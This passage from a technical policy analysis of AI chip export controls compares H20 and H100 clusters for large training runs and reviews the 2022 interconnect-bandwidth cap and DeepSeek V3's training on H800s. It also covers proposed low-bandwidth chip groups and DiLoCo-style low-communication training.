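The 67,000 H20s fill about 8,400 eight-chip servers, but the batch contains only 2,048 sequences. If each server worked on a different sequence, three-quarters of the servers would be idle at any moment. The H100 cluster has only 1,250 servers, so the batch has enough sequences for all of them.

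One solution is to use a larger batch. A batch 6.7 times as large would give each H20 replica 26 sequences, the same number as each H100 replica. But the gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample of text, and once that estimate is accurate enough, adding more text to the same step helps little. The batch size at which these diminishing returns set in is called the critical batch size.

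Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues (2018) for the improvement from one step:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half as much progress as it would with an infinitely large batch. The formula also implies that the total data needed to reach a given quality is proportional to 1 + (batch size / critical batch size).

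*Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 10 trillion tokens this gives about 30 million, somewhat above the 17 million in the example. The formula implies that with a batch 6.7 times as large as the example's, or 112 million tokens, the developer would need about three times as much data, and therefore computation, to train an equally good model. That would cancel most of the benefit of the extra chips. The estimate is rough because the fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters and researchers define the critical batch size differently.

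The critical batch size also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly on two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both it began near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. Increasing the batch size to follow this curve let the researchers train the smaller model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps. A developer with many slow chips could do the same, but would have trouble keeping them all busy early in the run.

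The better solution for the H20s is to split each sequence across several servers. Meta did this in the last stage of Llama 3's pre-training using context parallelism, which gives different parts of a sequence to different chips. The chips exchange some intermediate values in each layer, but they send much less data than with tensor parallelism. If the H20 cluster splits each sequence eight ways, it needs only 65 replicas, each processing about 31 sequences per step, and interleaving works again. The idle share falls to about 6%, slightly less than for the H100s.

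Meta's measurements suggest that this finer division lowers utilisation by a few percentage points. Llama 3's training ran at 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s. When Meta doubled the number of chips and kept the batch size the same, utilisation fell to 41%, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the drop to each replica's smaller share of the batch. Utilisation was 38% when Meta split each sequence 16 ways, but those sequences were also 16 times as long, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 41%.

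### Small pieces of work and large networks

Dividing a run more finely gives each chip smaller matrices to multiply. If the matrices are too small, the chip spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working at 8 bits can perform 299 multiply-accumulate steps in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. Square matrices must be at least about 900 numbers wide for the calculations to take as long as the memory transfers.

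This limit is less restrictive for slow chips. A chip with the H20's arithmetic rate and the H100's memory bandwidth would need matrices only about 130 numbers wide. Giving slower chips smaller pieces of work makes sense because a small piece takes a slow chip about as long to calculate as a larger piece takes a fast one. The problem would return if a rule reduced memory bandwidth along with arithmetic rate.

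The network grows with the number of chips, regardless of how fast they are. Meta's 24,000-chip cluster for Llama 3 had three layers of switches. Within a pod of 3,072 chips, every chip could send at full speed at the same time, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. The 10,000 H100s in the example would occupy four such pods and the 67,000 H20s would occupy 22, so much more of the gradient traffic would have to cross the links between pods. The larger cluster also needs 6.7 times as many connections at the bottom layer. DeepSeek avoided a third layer of switches to save money, but its cluster had 2,048 chips, and doing the same with 67,000 would be harder.

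Distance also adds delay. In the Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, latency between chips is 7 times as high across racks as within a rack, and 30 times as high across buildings. Keeping each replica within one building reduces the delay, because only gradients then cross between buildings. In separate tests between distant parts of the network, Meta's gradient exchange ran at about 40 to 45 GB/s, close to the 50 GB/s assumed above.

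There is good evidence that careful engineering can keep utilisation steady as clusters grow. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) claims more than 95% of perfect scaling when training on about a thousand chips. In a short test with 98,000 H100s, Meta achieved about 450 trillion operations per second per chip, or 45% of the 16-bit peak if the chips were using 16-bit arithmetic. That is as good as Llama 3's training achieved on a twelfth as many chips. But Meta's test model had several trillion parameters, so each chip had more to do than it would with a 500-billion-parameter model. The test also measured speed only while all the chips were running.

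### Failures

In ordinary synchronous training, every chip waits for the others at each step, and one failure stops the whole job. Engineers then replace the faulty server and restart from the most recent saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. The chance of a failure grows roughly in proportion to the number of components.

For Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. A later Meta job on about 32,000 chips did better, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At the small end, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Converted to the same units, the rates are fairly similar:

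| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s | 4.9 | Not given |
| About 16,000 H100s (Llama 3) | 3.8 | Over 90% |
| About 32,000 chips (Meta) | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| 100,000 chips (Meta's estimate) | 6.4 | 44% with full restarts |

The last row uses an estimate from Salpekar and colleagues of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes at that scale, even after much work to speed it up, which leaves as little as 8 minutes in every 18 for training. The estimate may be pessimistic. Scaling up the failure rate of the 32,000-chip job gives one failure about every 50 minutes, which would leave about 80% of the time for training. Two other estimates fall in between. *From Detection to Recovery* cites about 30 minutes, and *MCCL* (2026) cites less than half an hour from failed network links alone,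 even if each link lasts five years on average.

Slower chips probably do not fail much less often than faster ones. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, memory caused 23% of the interruptions and devices on the servers' internal connections caused 18%, while faulty arithmetic circuits caused only 7%. A chip with reduced arithmetic performance still needs memory, a server and network cables. If every 1,000 H20 servers have 2.3 to 4.9 failures a day, the 67,000-chip cluster would stop every 35 to 75 minutes. The 10,000 H100s would run for four to eight hours between failures.

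If each restart took 10 minutes, the H20 cluster would lose 13% to 29% of its time to restarts, compared with perhaps 1% or 2% for the H100s. Both would lose more time repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

Meta's remedy is to restart only the replica that contains the failed chip while the others continue. Engineers tested this on 98,000 H100s by deliberately stopping one of the 12 replicas, which stalled the whole cluster for about three minutes in total. They calculated that the method would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. In the H20 example, it would reduce the loss to between 5% and 10%. Meta ran the full-scale experiment only once, for a short time. It tested the effect on the finished model's quality with just 256 chips and found no lasting harm.

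Companies can also prevent some failures. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that when Nvidia trained a model on 6,144 H100s, it reduced the failure rate by a factor of 3.3 by identifying faulty machines more accurately and keeping them out of later restarts.

Some faults slow a job without stopping it, and one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. Other faults silently corrupt the calculation. Meta traced 37 interruptions on its 32,000-chip job to seven servers with such faults, and some of the investigations took days.

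Failures also make it risky to join slow chips into larger tensor-parallel groups, because one failed chip may force its whole group to stop. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulated a cluster of 32,000 chips and found that, 81% of the time, more than 0.1% of the chips were out of service. Losing 0.1% of the chips is enough to make 6% of the cluster unusable with groups of 64, but would make less than 1% unusable with groups of eight.

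### How far clusters can scale

Beyond some size, adding chips to a run no longer increases computing power in proportion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where this happens for three-month runs by simulating many ways of dividing the work and finding the point where utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For ordinary models on H100s, they found a limit of about 2 × 10^28 operations, more than 600 times the size of the example. They assumed that chips never fail.

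Beyond that point, bandwidth is the first obstacle. Utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling a cluster's output takes about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips, which is expensive but possible. Latency is the harder obstacle, because each layer and each step must wait for the one before, and every calculation and message takes at least a few microseconds. Once these minimum delays determine how fast the run can go, adding chips doesn't speed it up. The estimated absolute limit for a three-month run is about 2 × 10^31 operations.

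Their simplified equations also show what happens when the chips are slower. For bandwidth, the largest run at good utilisation is proportional to:

(network bandwidth² × memory bandwidth / arithmetic rate²)²

A lower arithmetic rate raises the bandwidth limit. If a chip had the H20's arithmetic rate but kept the H100's links and memory, the limit would rise about 2,000-fold, to around 4 × 10^31 operations. Latency would become a problem earlier, at about 3 × 10^30 operations. That threshold depends on the batch size, the number of layers, the length of the run and the delay per operation, but not on the chip's arithmetic rate.

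The limit is much lower if bandwidth falls along with arithmetic speed. A chip with 6.7 times less arithmetic, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth than an H100 would reach its limit at about 4 × 10^26 operations. That is enough for the example run, but not for one 20 times as large. Halving only the network bandwidth would lower the limit sixteenfold. Bandwidth also matters in the simulations. Older A100s reach about 3 × 10^28 operations, slightly more than the H100, because Nvidia roughly tripled the arithmetic rate between the two generations but only doubled the bandwidth between servers.

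These limits are very uncertain, as the paper emphasises, and they depend most on how fast the critical batch size grows. In the paper's main scenario, it grows with the sixth root of training computation. If it grew roughly with the cube root, as DeepSeek researchers reported in 2024, the H100's limit would rise from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 operations. Later work puts the growth between these two rates. The formula quoted in *Power Lines*, combined with the Chinchilla rule, implies that the critical batch size grows with computation to the power of about 0.24. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also reports that it grows with computation, mostly because larger runs use more data. This suggests that the main scenario is somewhat pessimistic, though all the fits come from models far smaller than those in question.

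### When slower chips are a good substitute

For a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, H20s with fast links are close to a perfect substitute for H100s. If dividing the work more finely lowers utilisation from 40% to 38%, and the developer can restart failed replicas separately, the run needs roughly 73,000 to 77,000 H20s instead of 67,000, an increase of 10% to 15%. If every failure forces a full restart, it needs about 80,000 to 96,000. An experienced developer would probably fall in the first range, and one without Meta's software in the second. In both cases, the run needs more H20s than H100s mainly because the H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast, and the loss of utilisation adds comparatively few chips.

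Replacing fast chips with a larger number of slower ones works less well when the links between them are also slow. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes data-centre chips from gaming cards mainly by interconnect bandwidth, and argues that the largest runs effectively require data-centre chips unless the developer accepts a large loss of efficiency. For example, tensor parallelism that takes one second per step on a server's internal links takes almost nine seconds over an ordinary network.

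It also works less well when the gap between chips is wider. Replacing 10,000 B300s for 8-bit work, at 15 H20s each, would take 150,000 H20s in nearly 19,000 servers. At the failure rates above, such a cluster would stop every 16 to 33 minutes. Full restarts would waste a third to two-thirds of its time, and each batch would have to be divided among 15 times as many chips.

A shorter deadline has a similar effect, because the developer has to divide the same batches among more chips. With 180 days instead of 90, the developer in the example could use half as many H20s. There would be half as many failures per day, and each chip would handle a larger piece of each batch.

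All these figures assume one closely connected cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large run together. That would make it easier to house so many chips.

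## The 2022 cap on interconnect bandwidth and the chips designed to meet it

Nvidia's first two chips designed to meet the US thresholds, the A800 and H800, combined fast arithmetic with slow links, the reverse of the H20. They did so because the October 2022 rule left a chip uncontrolled if its links were slow enough, however fast its arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s and described in detail how it coped with the slower links. BIS had dropped the interconnect criterion by then.

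### The October 2022 test

Under the 2022 rule, ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if it met both of these criteria:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s or more
- a performance score of 4,800 or more

The score was the earlier version of TPP, which gives the same numbers for the chips discussed here. For bandwidth, the Bureau of Industry and Security added up all of a chip's inputs and outputs, so a link that could send 200 GB/s and receive 200 GB/s counted as 400 GB/s. It excluded connections to volatile memory, such as HBM. An A100 exchanges about 2,000 GB/s with its own memory, so including those connections would have made the criterion pointless. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by slowing the links with a software setting that a buyer could reverse.

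The A100 is almost exactly at both thresholds. It scores 4,992, and NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between the chips in a server, gives it 600 GB/s of bandwidth. BIS probably based the test on that chip.

The same rule contained a much weaker entry, 3A991.p, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second or have at least 150 GB/s of bandwidth. This entry required a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. A chip that missed either criterion in 3A090 fell under 3A991.p instead, and most civilian buyers in China could import it without a licence.

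### Why a cap on links seemed useful

Large training runs depend on how well chips work together, which a performance score does not measure. In the earlier 500-billion-parameter example, tensor-parallel traffic would take nine times as long over an ordinary network as over the H100's internal links. A limit on link bandwidth, unlike a limit on arithmetic, could therefore make it harder to use many chips together.

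The definition of a supercomputer in the 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reflects similar thinking. A note to the definition describes thousands of "closely coupled compute cores". When a company asked about this phrase, BIS replied in 2023 that it meant cores in one location with a high-speed connection, not computers that communicate over long distances through the internet.

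Because a chip had to meet both criteria, the control also excluded chips that BIS had less reason to worry about. The RTX 4090 gaming card scores above 4,800, but its only connection to other chips is a standard PCIe slot with about 64 GB/s, so the 2022 test did not cover it. The test also excluded the chips inside network switches, which have very high bandwidth but do little arithmetic. BIS said in 2023 that it had never meant the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment.

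The drawback of "and" was that a chip with less than 600 GB/s of bandwidth could have any score at all.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800 in March 2023. The A800 is an A100 with a third less NVLink bandwidth, and the H800 is an H100 with 56% less. Both kept the original chip's 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic rates and its memory bandwidth.

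| Chip | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score | GB/s per trillion operations | 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.9 | Controlled |
| A800 | 400 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.3 | Not controlled |
| H100 | 900 | 989 | 15,832 | 0.9 | Controlled |
| H800 | 400 | 989 | 15,832 | 0.4 | Not controlled |

Published figures for the bandwidth of the H800's links vary, partly because people measure it differently. Zhao and colleagues, engineers at DeepSeek, report that it was cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. That is 200 GB/s in each direction, of which they could achieve about 160 in practice. A PCIe connection adds as much as 128 GB/s to the total that counts under the rule, which still leaves the H800 below the 600 GB/s cap.

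Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit performance, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to regulatory compliance. The 3A090 test did not require this, since the H100's high score comes from its 8-bit and 16-bit performance. The separate control on supercomputers is a more likely reason. It applied to systems in China that could perform 10^17 64-bit operations per second in a limited space, a level that about 1,500 H100s would reach. AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic, so the reduction made little difference to AI developers.

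Oddly, a Chinese company could not buy an A100 without a licence, but could buy an H800, which had more than three times the A100's arithmetic rate and two-thirds of its link bandwidth. The A800 had more link bandwidth relative to its arithmetic rate than the H100, so A800s would have spent a smaller share of their time waiting for data from each other.

The H800 was the more unbalanced of the two. If a developer ran the 500-billion-parameter example on H800s without changing anything, the tensor-parallel traffic would take 2.2 seconds per step instead of one. That would lengthen the 13-second step by about 9%, assuming none of the traffic overlapped with computation. The developer could offset the slowdown with roughly 9% more chips.

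The cap also did not affect the links between servers, which run through separate network cards. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had a card that carried 50 GB/s in each direction, the same speed as in the H100 example.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek (2024) reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. The main stage of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Training the model to handle longer text took another 119,000 chip-hours, and final tuning took 5,000.

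The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per hour. This widely quoted figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Most of V3's traffic consists of tokens travelling to their experts and back. DeepSeek estimated that without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on computation. Its engineers used several methods to reduce the communication time or overlap it with computation.

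DeepSeek split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, but did not use tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices across chips. Zhao and colleagues say that tensor parallelism was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. Tensor parallelism also spreads a model's memory needs over several chips. To make the model fit without it, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate values when needed, stored others at lower precision and moved one running average of the weights to the servers' ordinary memory.

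DeepSeek reduced the traffic between servers by changing its model so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. Each expert layer has 256 experts spread over eight servers, and each token uses eight experts. DeepSeek sends a token only once to each server that holds any of its experts, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside, so the traffic between servers depends on how many servers a token visits and not on how many experts it uses. The limit of four servers halves the worst case. Without the limit, if the model chose experts at random, a token would visit a little over five servers on average, so the typical saving would be closer to a quarter.

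DeepSeek halves the traffic to the experts by sending tokens as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The results return at 16 bits because accuracy matters more there. DeepSeek also tested its own number format, which was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats, but left it out because converting values to and from it could have added 50% to 100% to the communication time.

DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, pairs the forward calculation for one microbatch with the backward calculation for another, so that a chip can work on one while the other's tokens are travelling. According to DeepSeek, this hides almost all of the delay from expert traffic. DualPipe also reduces the time that chips wait for work to reach their stage, by roughly two-thirds with 16 stages according to DeepSeek's formulas, if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Microbatches enter the pipeline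 from both ends, so each chip has to hold parameters for two stages instead of one.

The large batch probably helped too. For most of the run it contained 15,360 sequences, or about 63 million tokens, which gave each of the 128 chips in a stage 120 sequences per step, plenty to keep a pipeline busy.

### What the slower links cost DeepSeek

The clearest loss is in processing capacity. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, and DeepSeek assigned 20 of them to communication. Those 20 forwarded data between the network and NVLink, added up results from different experts and converted number formats. DeepSeek says that this "will limit the computational throughput", because their matrix circuits sit idle. The chip loses at most 15% of its arithmetic capacity.

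Only part of this loss comes from the export rules. An H100 cluster that sent tokens between servers in the same way would also need processing units to forward them. The gap between internal and external bandwidth is wider on an H100 (9 to 1) than on an H800 (about 4 to 1). Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to add dedicated communication circuits to future chips, which suggests that they see this as a general weakness of the hardware, not just of the export version.

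DeepSeek's figures also show that the reduced NVLink had spare capacity. With each token sent to four servers, the links inside each server could have delivered it to a total of 13 experts without slowing traffic between servers, but V3 uses only eight per token. For this model, the network between servers was the tighter constraint, and the cap did not apply to it.

No matching run on H100s exists to measure the overall slowdown, but Meta's training of Llama 3 allows a rough comparison. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations for the main stage. Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 390 trillion operations per second for each H800. Meta's utilisation of 38% to 43% corresponds to 380 to 425 trillion on each H100.

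This apparent tie overstates the H800s' performance, because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits, where the chip's peak rate is twice as high as at 16 bits. Utilisation was 39% measured against the 16-bit peak, but below 20% measured against the 8-bit peak. Some of the shortfall comes from keeping sensitive calculations at higher precision, and some from the difficulty of keeping any hardware busy with a mixture-of-experts model. It is hard to tell how much comes from the slower links. DeepSeek overlapped most of the traffic with computation, so the loss from the links is probably well below the 15% of processing units that it set aside.

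DeepSeek also had to do extra engineering. Its programmers wrote their own communication software, partly in a low-level language that controls individual chip instructions, and they designed the model around the network. A less skilled team would have had more trouble. But much of this work only has to be done once, and DeepSeek has since released its communication library, DeepEP, for anyone to use.

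The small number of chips may have been a greater handicap. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same efficiency, eight times as many H800s could have trained V3 in about a week, or a much larger model in two months.

### Why BIS removed the criterion

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on whether these chips needed a broader or different control. A year later, it replaced the test, explaining that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The A800 and H800 fit that description.

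Removing the bandwidth condition tightened the control, because a score of 4,800 was then enough on its own to trigger it. Both chips therefore needed a full licence for China.

The bandwidth criterion had also been a convenient way to exclude gaming cards from the controls. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres later served this purpose, but it depends on a judgement about design and marketing, which is less precise than a bandwidth limit in gigabytes per second.

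One commenter also asked BIS to clarify how to measure bandwidth by defining the transfer rate and explaining how to add it up over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it was retaining this parameter in the revised entry. But the revised 3A090 thresholds contain only TPP and performance density, so the reply is probably a drafting error.

The new rule took effect in November 2023, too late to affect H800s that had already reached China. DeepSeek published V3 more than a year later.

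### Was the idea wrong, or the number?

Developers can reduce the effect of a bandwidth cap, because the amount of data that chips exchange depends on the model and on how the work is divided among the chips. A developer who knows how fast the links are can choose both to suit them, as DeepSeek did with V3. That example has encouraged the view that bandwidth caps do not work because good engineers will find a way around them, which is partly right. A cap on arithmetic is harder to design around, since the chips still have to do the calculations that the model needs.

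But the 2022 cap is a poor test of the idea because it was mild. It allowed two-thirds of the A100's link speed, did not slow the network between servers, and did not limit the arithmetic speed of chips that stayed under it. V3's training run was also fairly small, using about an eighth of the computation in the 500-billion-parameter example.

Under the scaling formula from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, if all of an H100's network links were slower by a factor of 2.25, as the H800's internal links are, the largest run at good utilisation would shrink about 26-fold, to roughly 8 × 10^26 operations. That is still about 200 times the size of V3's main training stage. The H800's limit would be higher, because its external links kept the H100's speed.

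The evidence is therefore more consistent with a badly chosen threshold than with a flaw in the idea of capping interconnect bandwidth. It does not show that a stricter cap would have succeeded, and we cannot determine from V3 whether one would have.

The level of the cap and the word "and" were separate problems. BIS could have lowered the cap to 150 GB/s, the figure it used in its lower tier, without changing the "and". The A800 and H800 would then have needed licences, while the RTX 4090 would still not have needed one. But Nvidia could then have made a chip with even slower links and the H100's full arithmetic rate. Such a chip would be awkward for large training runs, but still very useful for running models that fit on one chip and for training methods that rarely exchange data between chips.

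If the rule had said "or" instead of "and", the exact bandwidth figure would hardly have mattered for these two chips, because their scores alone would have made them subject to the controls. BIS would have had to exempt network switches and decide how to treat gaming cards, but the result for data-centre AI chips would have been close to the rule it adopted a year later. The "and" was the more damaging of the two faults because it let Nvidia sell its newest and fastest design in China at full arithmetic speed for most of 2023.

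## Stricter interconnect limits and training that needs little communication

Some researchers have proposed an interconnect limit nearly five million times lower than the 2022 criterion of 600 GB/s. A whole group of chips would share 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s) for communication outside the group, while chips inside it would still communicate with each other at full speed. An operator could use each group to run a large model for customers, but could not easily combine many groups to train one.

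Whether such a limit would work depends on how much data the groups must exchange during training. Methods developed since 2023 have cut that amount more than a hundredfold.

### Fast links inside a group, slow links outside

In the basic design, called a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a unit, and each chip accepts fast connections only from the others in that unit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits this design to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues. A more flexible version caps how many other chips each chip will communicate with, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap later.

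Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network instead, so that it also works for chips already in use. They suggest groups of 128 H100s, the number that held each copy of Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model for most of its training. Each group could send and receive at most 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 KB/s. Large training runs would still be possible but would take about 100 times as long.

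The proposal relies on the fact that training sends far more data than inference. A group running a finished model receives and sends text, and each token in Llama 3's vocabulary fits in 17 bits. A group taking part in ordinary data-parallel training has to exchange 405 billion numbers at every step. Scher and Thiergart estimate the traffic in each direction as follows:

| Traffic for a group of 128 H100s | Rate |
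|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients sent 100 times less often and compressed 100-fold | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Text read by a finished model | 85 KB/s |

The second row is their allowance for low-communication training, and the limit is about 100 times below it.

A developer could also try pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers of the model in each group. If each group passed 5,000 16-bit numbers per token to the next, the limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama 3.

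A group could still train smaller models by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, a little over 1% of the 3 × 10^25 in the earlier example.

### The cost to inference

The groups have to be large enough to run models efficiently. Llama 3's largest model does not fit on eight H100s at 16-bit precision, and Scher and Thiergart expect significant efficiency gains from groups of perhaps 128 chips. Fast links are especially useful for prefill, when a model reads its prompt. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) lists both prefill and training as work that needs high sustained bandwidth for every chip.

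A maximum of 128 chips per group would have little effect on most operators at present. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) states that electrical wiring limits the fastest groups to a single rack of about 72 to 144 chips, and argues for optical links that could join more than 1,152. In 90 days, 1,152 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, almost as many as DeepSeek used for V3's main training stage. If groups of that size became standard, a regulator would have to choose between making inference less efficient and letting a single group train a model like V3.

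Loading Llama 3's largest model into a group at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally allows fast connections, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit might also prevent operators from offering models that generate images and video, which need far more data than text.

### What engineers would have to build

Scher and Thiergart think their network version is highly feasible and could be ready in less than two years. It needs slower connections between groups, a switch whose position inspectors can see, regular visits and security cameras. Inspectors would not need access to code or data, but they would need to rule out hidden connections. A radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training, so each group might have to be in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

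This approach suits a treaty between countries that accept inspections. It suits export controls less well, because US officials cannot count on getting into Chinese data centres, so the chips themselves would have to enforce the limit.

O'Gara and colleagues explain that a chip in a fixed set would need a hardware root of trust, a protected component that would check for unauthorised changes and disable the chip if it found any. Encrypting the links would let regulators control which chips can communicate by controlling who gets the keys. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its PCIe connection, but NVLink would probably need them too.

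Chips also fail often enough that owners must be able to replace them without gaining a way to add unapproved ones. An attacker may not need to tamper with every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged gradients between groups.

Enforcement of this kind is still at an early stage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites research that found enforcement mechanisms were mostly policy proposals. It presents a way to slow down a chip by restricting its internal memory, but this was tested only in simulation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) expects that many commercial security designs would not be secure enough for international agreements. A US policy proposal, *conditional export controls on ai chips* (rebuilding.tech), lists fixed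 sets and bandwidth bottlenecks as possible export conditions, but says some of its mechanisms may take years to develop.

### How DiLoCo works

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes ordinary large-scale training as dependent on fast links, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, relaxes the first of these requirements. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure for M groups of chips:

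1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains by itself for H steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the data. Group m ends up with weights θₘ.
3. Each group calculates its total change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The groups exchange these changes and average them to get Δ.
5. An outer update applies Δ to the original weights θ, and every group continues from the result.

The simplest outer update would be θ − Δ, which is the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo instead multiplies the change by an outer learning rate and adds momentum, a running total of earlier changes. If the groups keep moving the weights in the same direction, momentum makes the updates larger.

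Each exchange involves as much data as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Charles and colleagues mostly used 30 inner steps but also tried up to 300.

They compared the finished models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 2 groups | DiLoCo, 4 groups | DiLoCo, 8 groups |
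|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Loss falls slowly as models grow, so even these small differences take extra computation to offset. By the study's fitted curves, a developer would need about 6% more computation to make up for a 0.3% higher loss and roughly a quarter more to make up for a 1.1% higher loss. The penalty shrinks as models get larger and grows as the number of groups increases.

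DiLoCo also works well with larger batches. According to the same fits, the best batch size roughly doubles as the number of groups rises from one to eight. This helps a developer who has many slow chips and would otherwise reach the critical batch size.

### Sending updates in pieces

The original method reduces average traffic, but the groups still send the whole update at once and wait for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The groups send only a few layers at a time, on a staggered schedule. They keep training while the data travels, then blend the result into their current weights. They also compress each number in the update to 4 bits.

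The researchers tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters, with training split between two groups that exchanged each part of the model every 100 steps. With 250 billion training tokens, the streaming method and ordinary training both reached a loss of 2.45. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and would have taken 1,097 hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s). The streaming method exchanged 11 terabytes and would have taken 8.75 hours over the same link, compared with 6.75 hours over an infinitely fast one. The 400-fold reduction in data comes from exchanging 100 times less often and using a quarter as many bits for each number.

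The three changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports training runs of 1.5-billion-parameter models that overlapped communication with training but did not send the update in pieces. The runs became unstable and failed within about 900 steps.

This is a reason for caution about Scher and Thiergart's assumption that developers can combine 100-fold compression with exchanges 100 times less frequent. The compression result they cite also comes from fine-tuning existing models, which is easier than training from scratch. Overestimating progress is the safer mistake for a regulator, though, because it leads to a stricter limit.

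### Exchanging one update over a slow link

The earlier example of a 500-billion-parameter model, trained on 10,000 H100s in groups of 128, shows how much these methods help. At 16 bits per number, one update is 1,000 GB, or 8,000 gigabits. Sending it takes 80 seconds at 100 Gb/s, 2.2 hours at 1 Gb/s and 93 days at 1 Mb/s.

In ordinary training, the groups need to do this after every 13-second step. With 300 inner steps, they do it once every 65 minutes. If they also use 4-bit numbers, the update shrinks to 250 GB and takes 33 minutes at 1 Gb/s. The table shows how many times as long the whole run would take if the groups stopped to wait for each exchange:

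| Link for each group | Every step, 16 bits | Every 300 steps, 16 bits | Every 300 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 7 | 1.02 | 1.005 |
| 1 Gb/s | 616 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 Mb/s | 615,000 | 2,050 | 514 |

At 1 Gb/s, a run that would otherwise take 90 days would take about 150 years with ordinary training and about four and a half months with low-communication training. Streaming could remove most of the remaining delay. If the groups sent three of the model's 128 layers at a time, each piece would take about 47 seconds to send, which is less than the time needed for four training steps. Douillard and colleagues found that groups can train for five steps while they wait for a piece, with very little effect on the loss.

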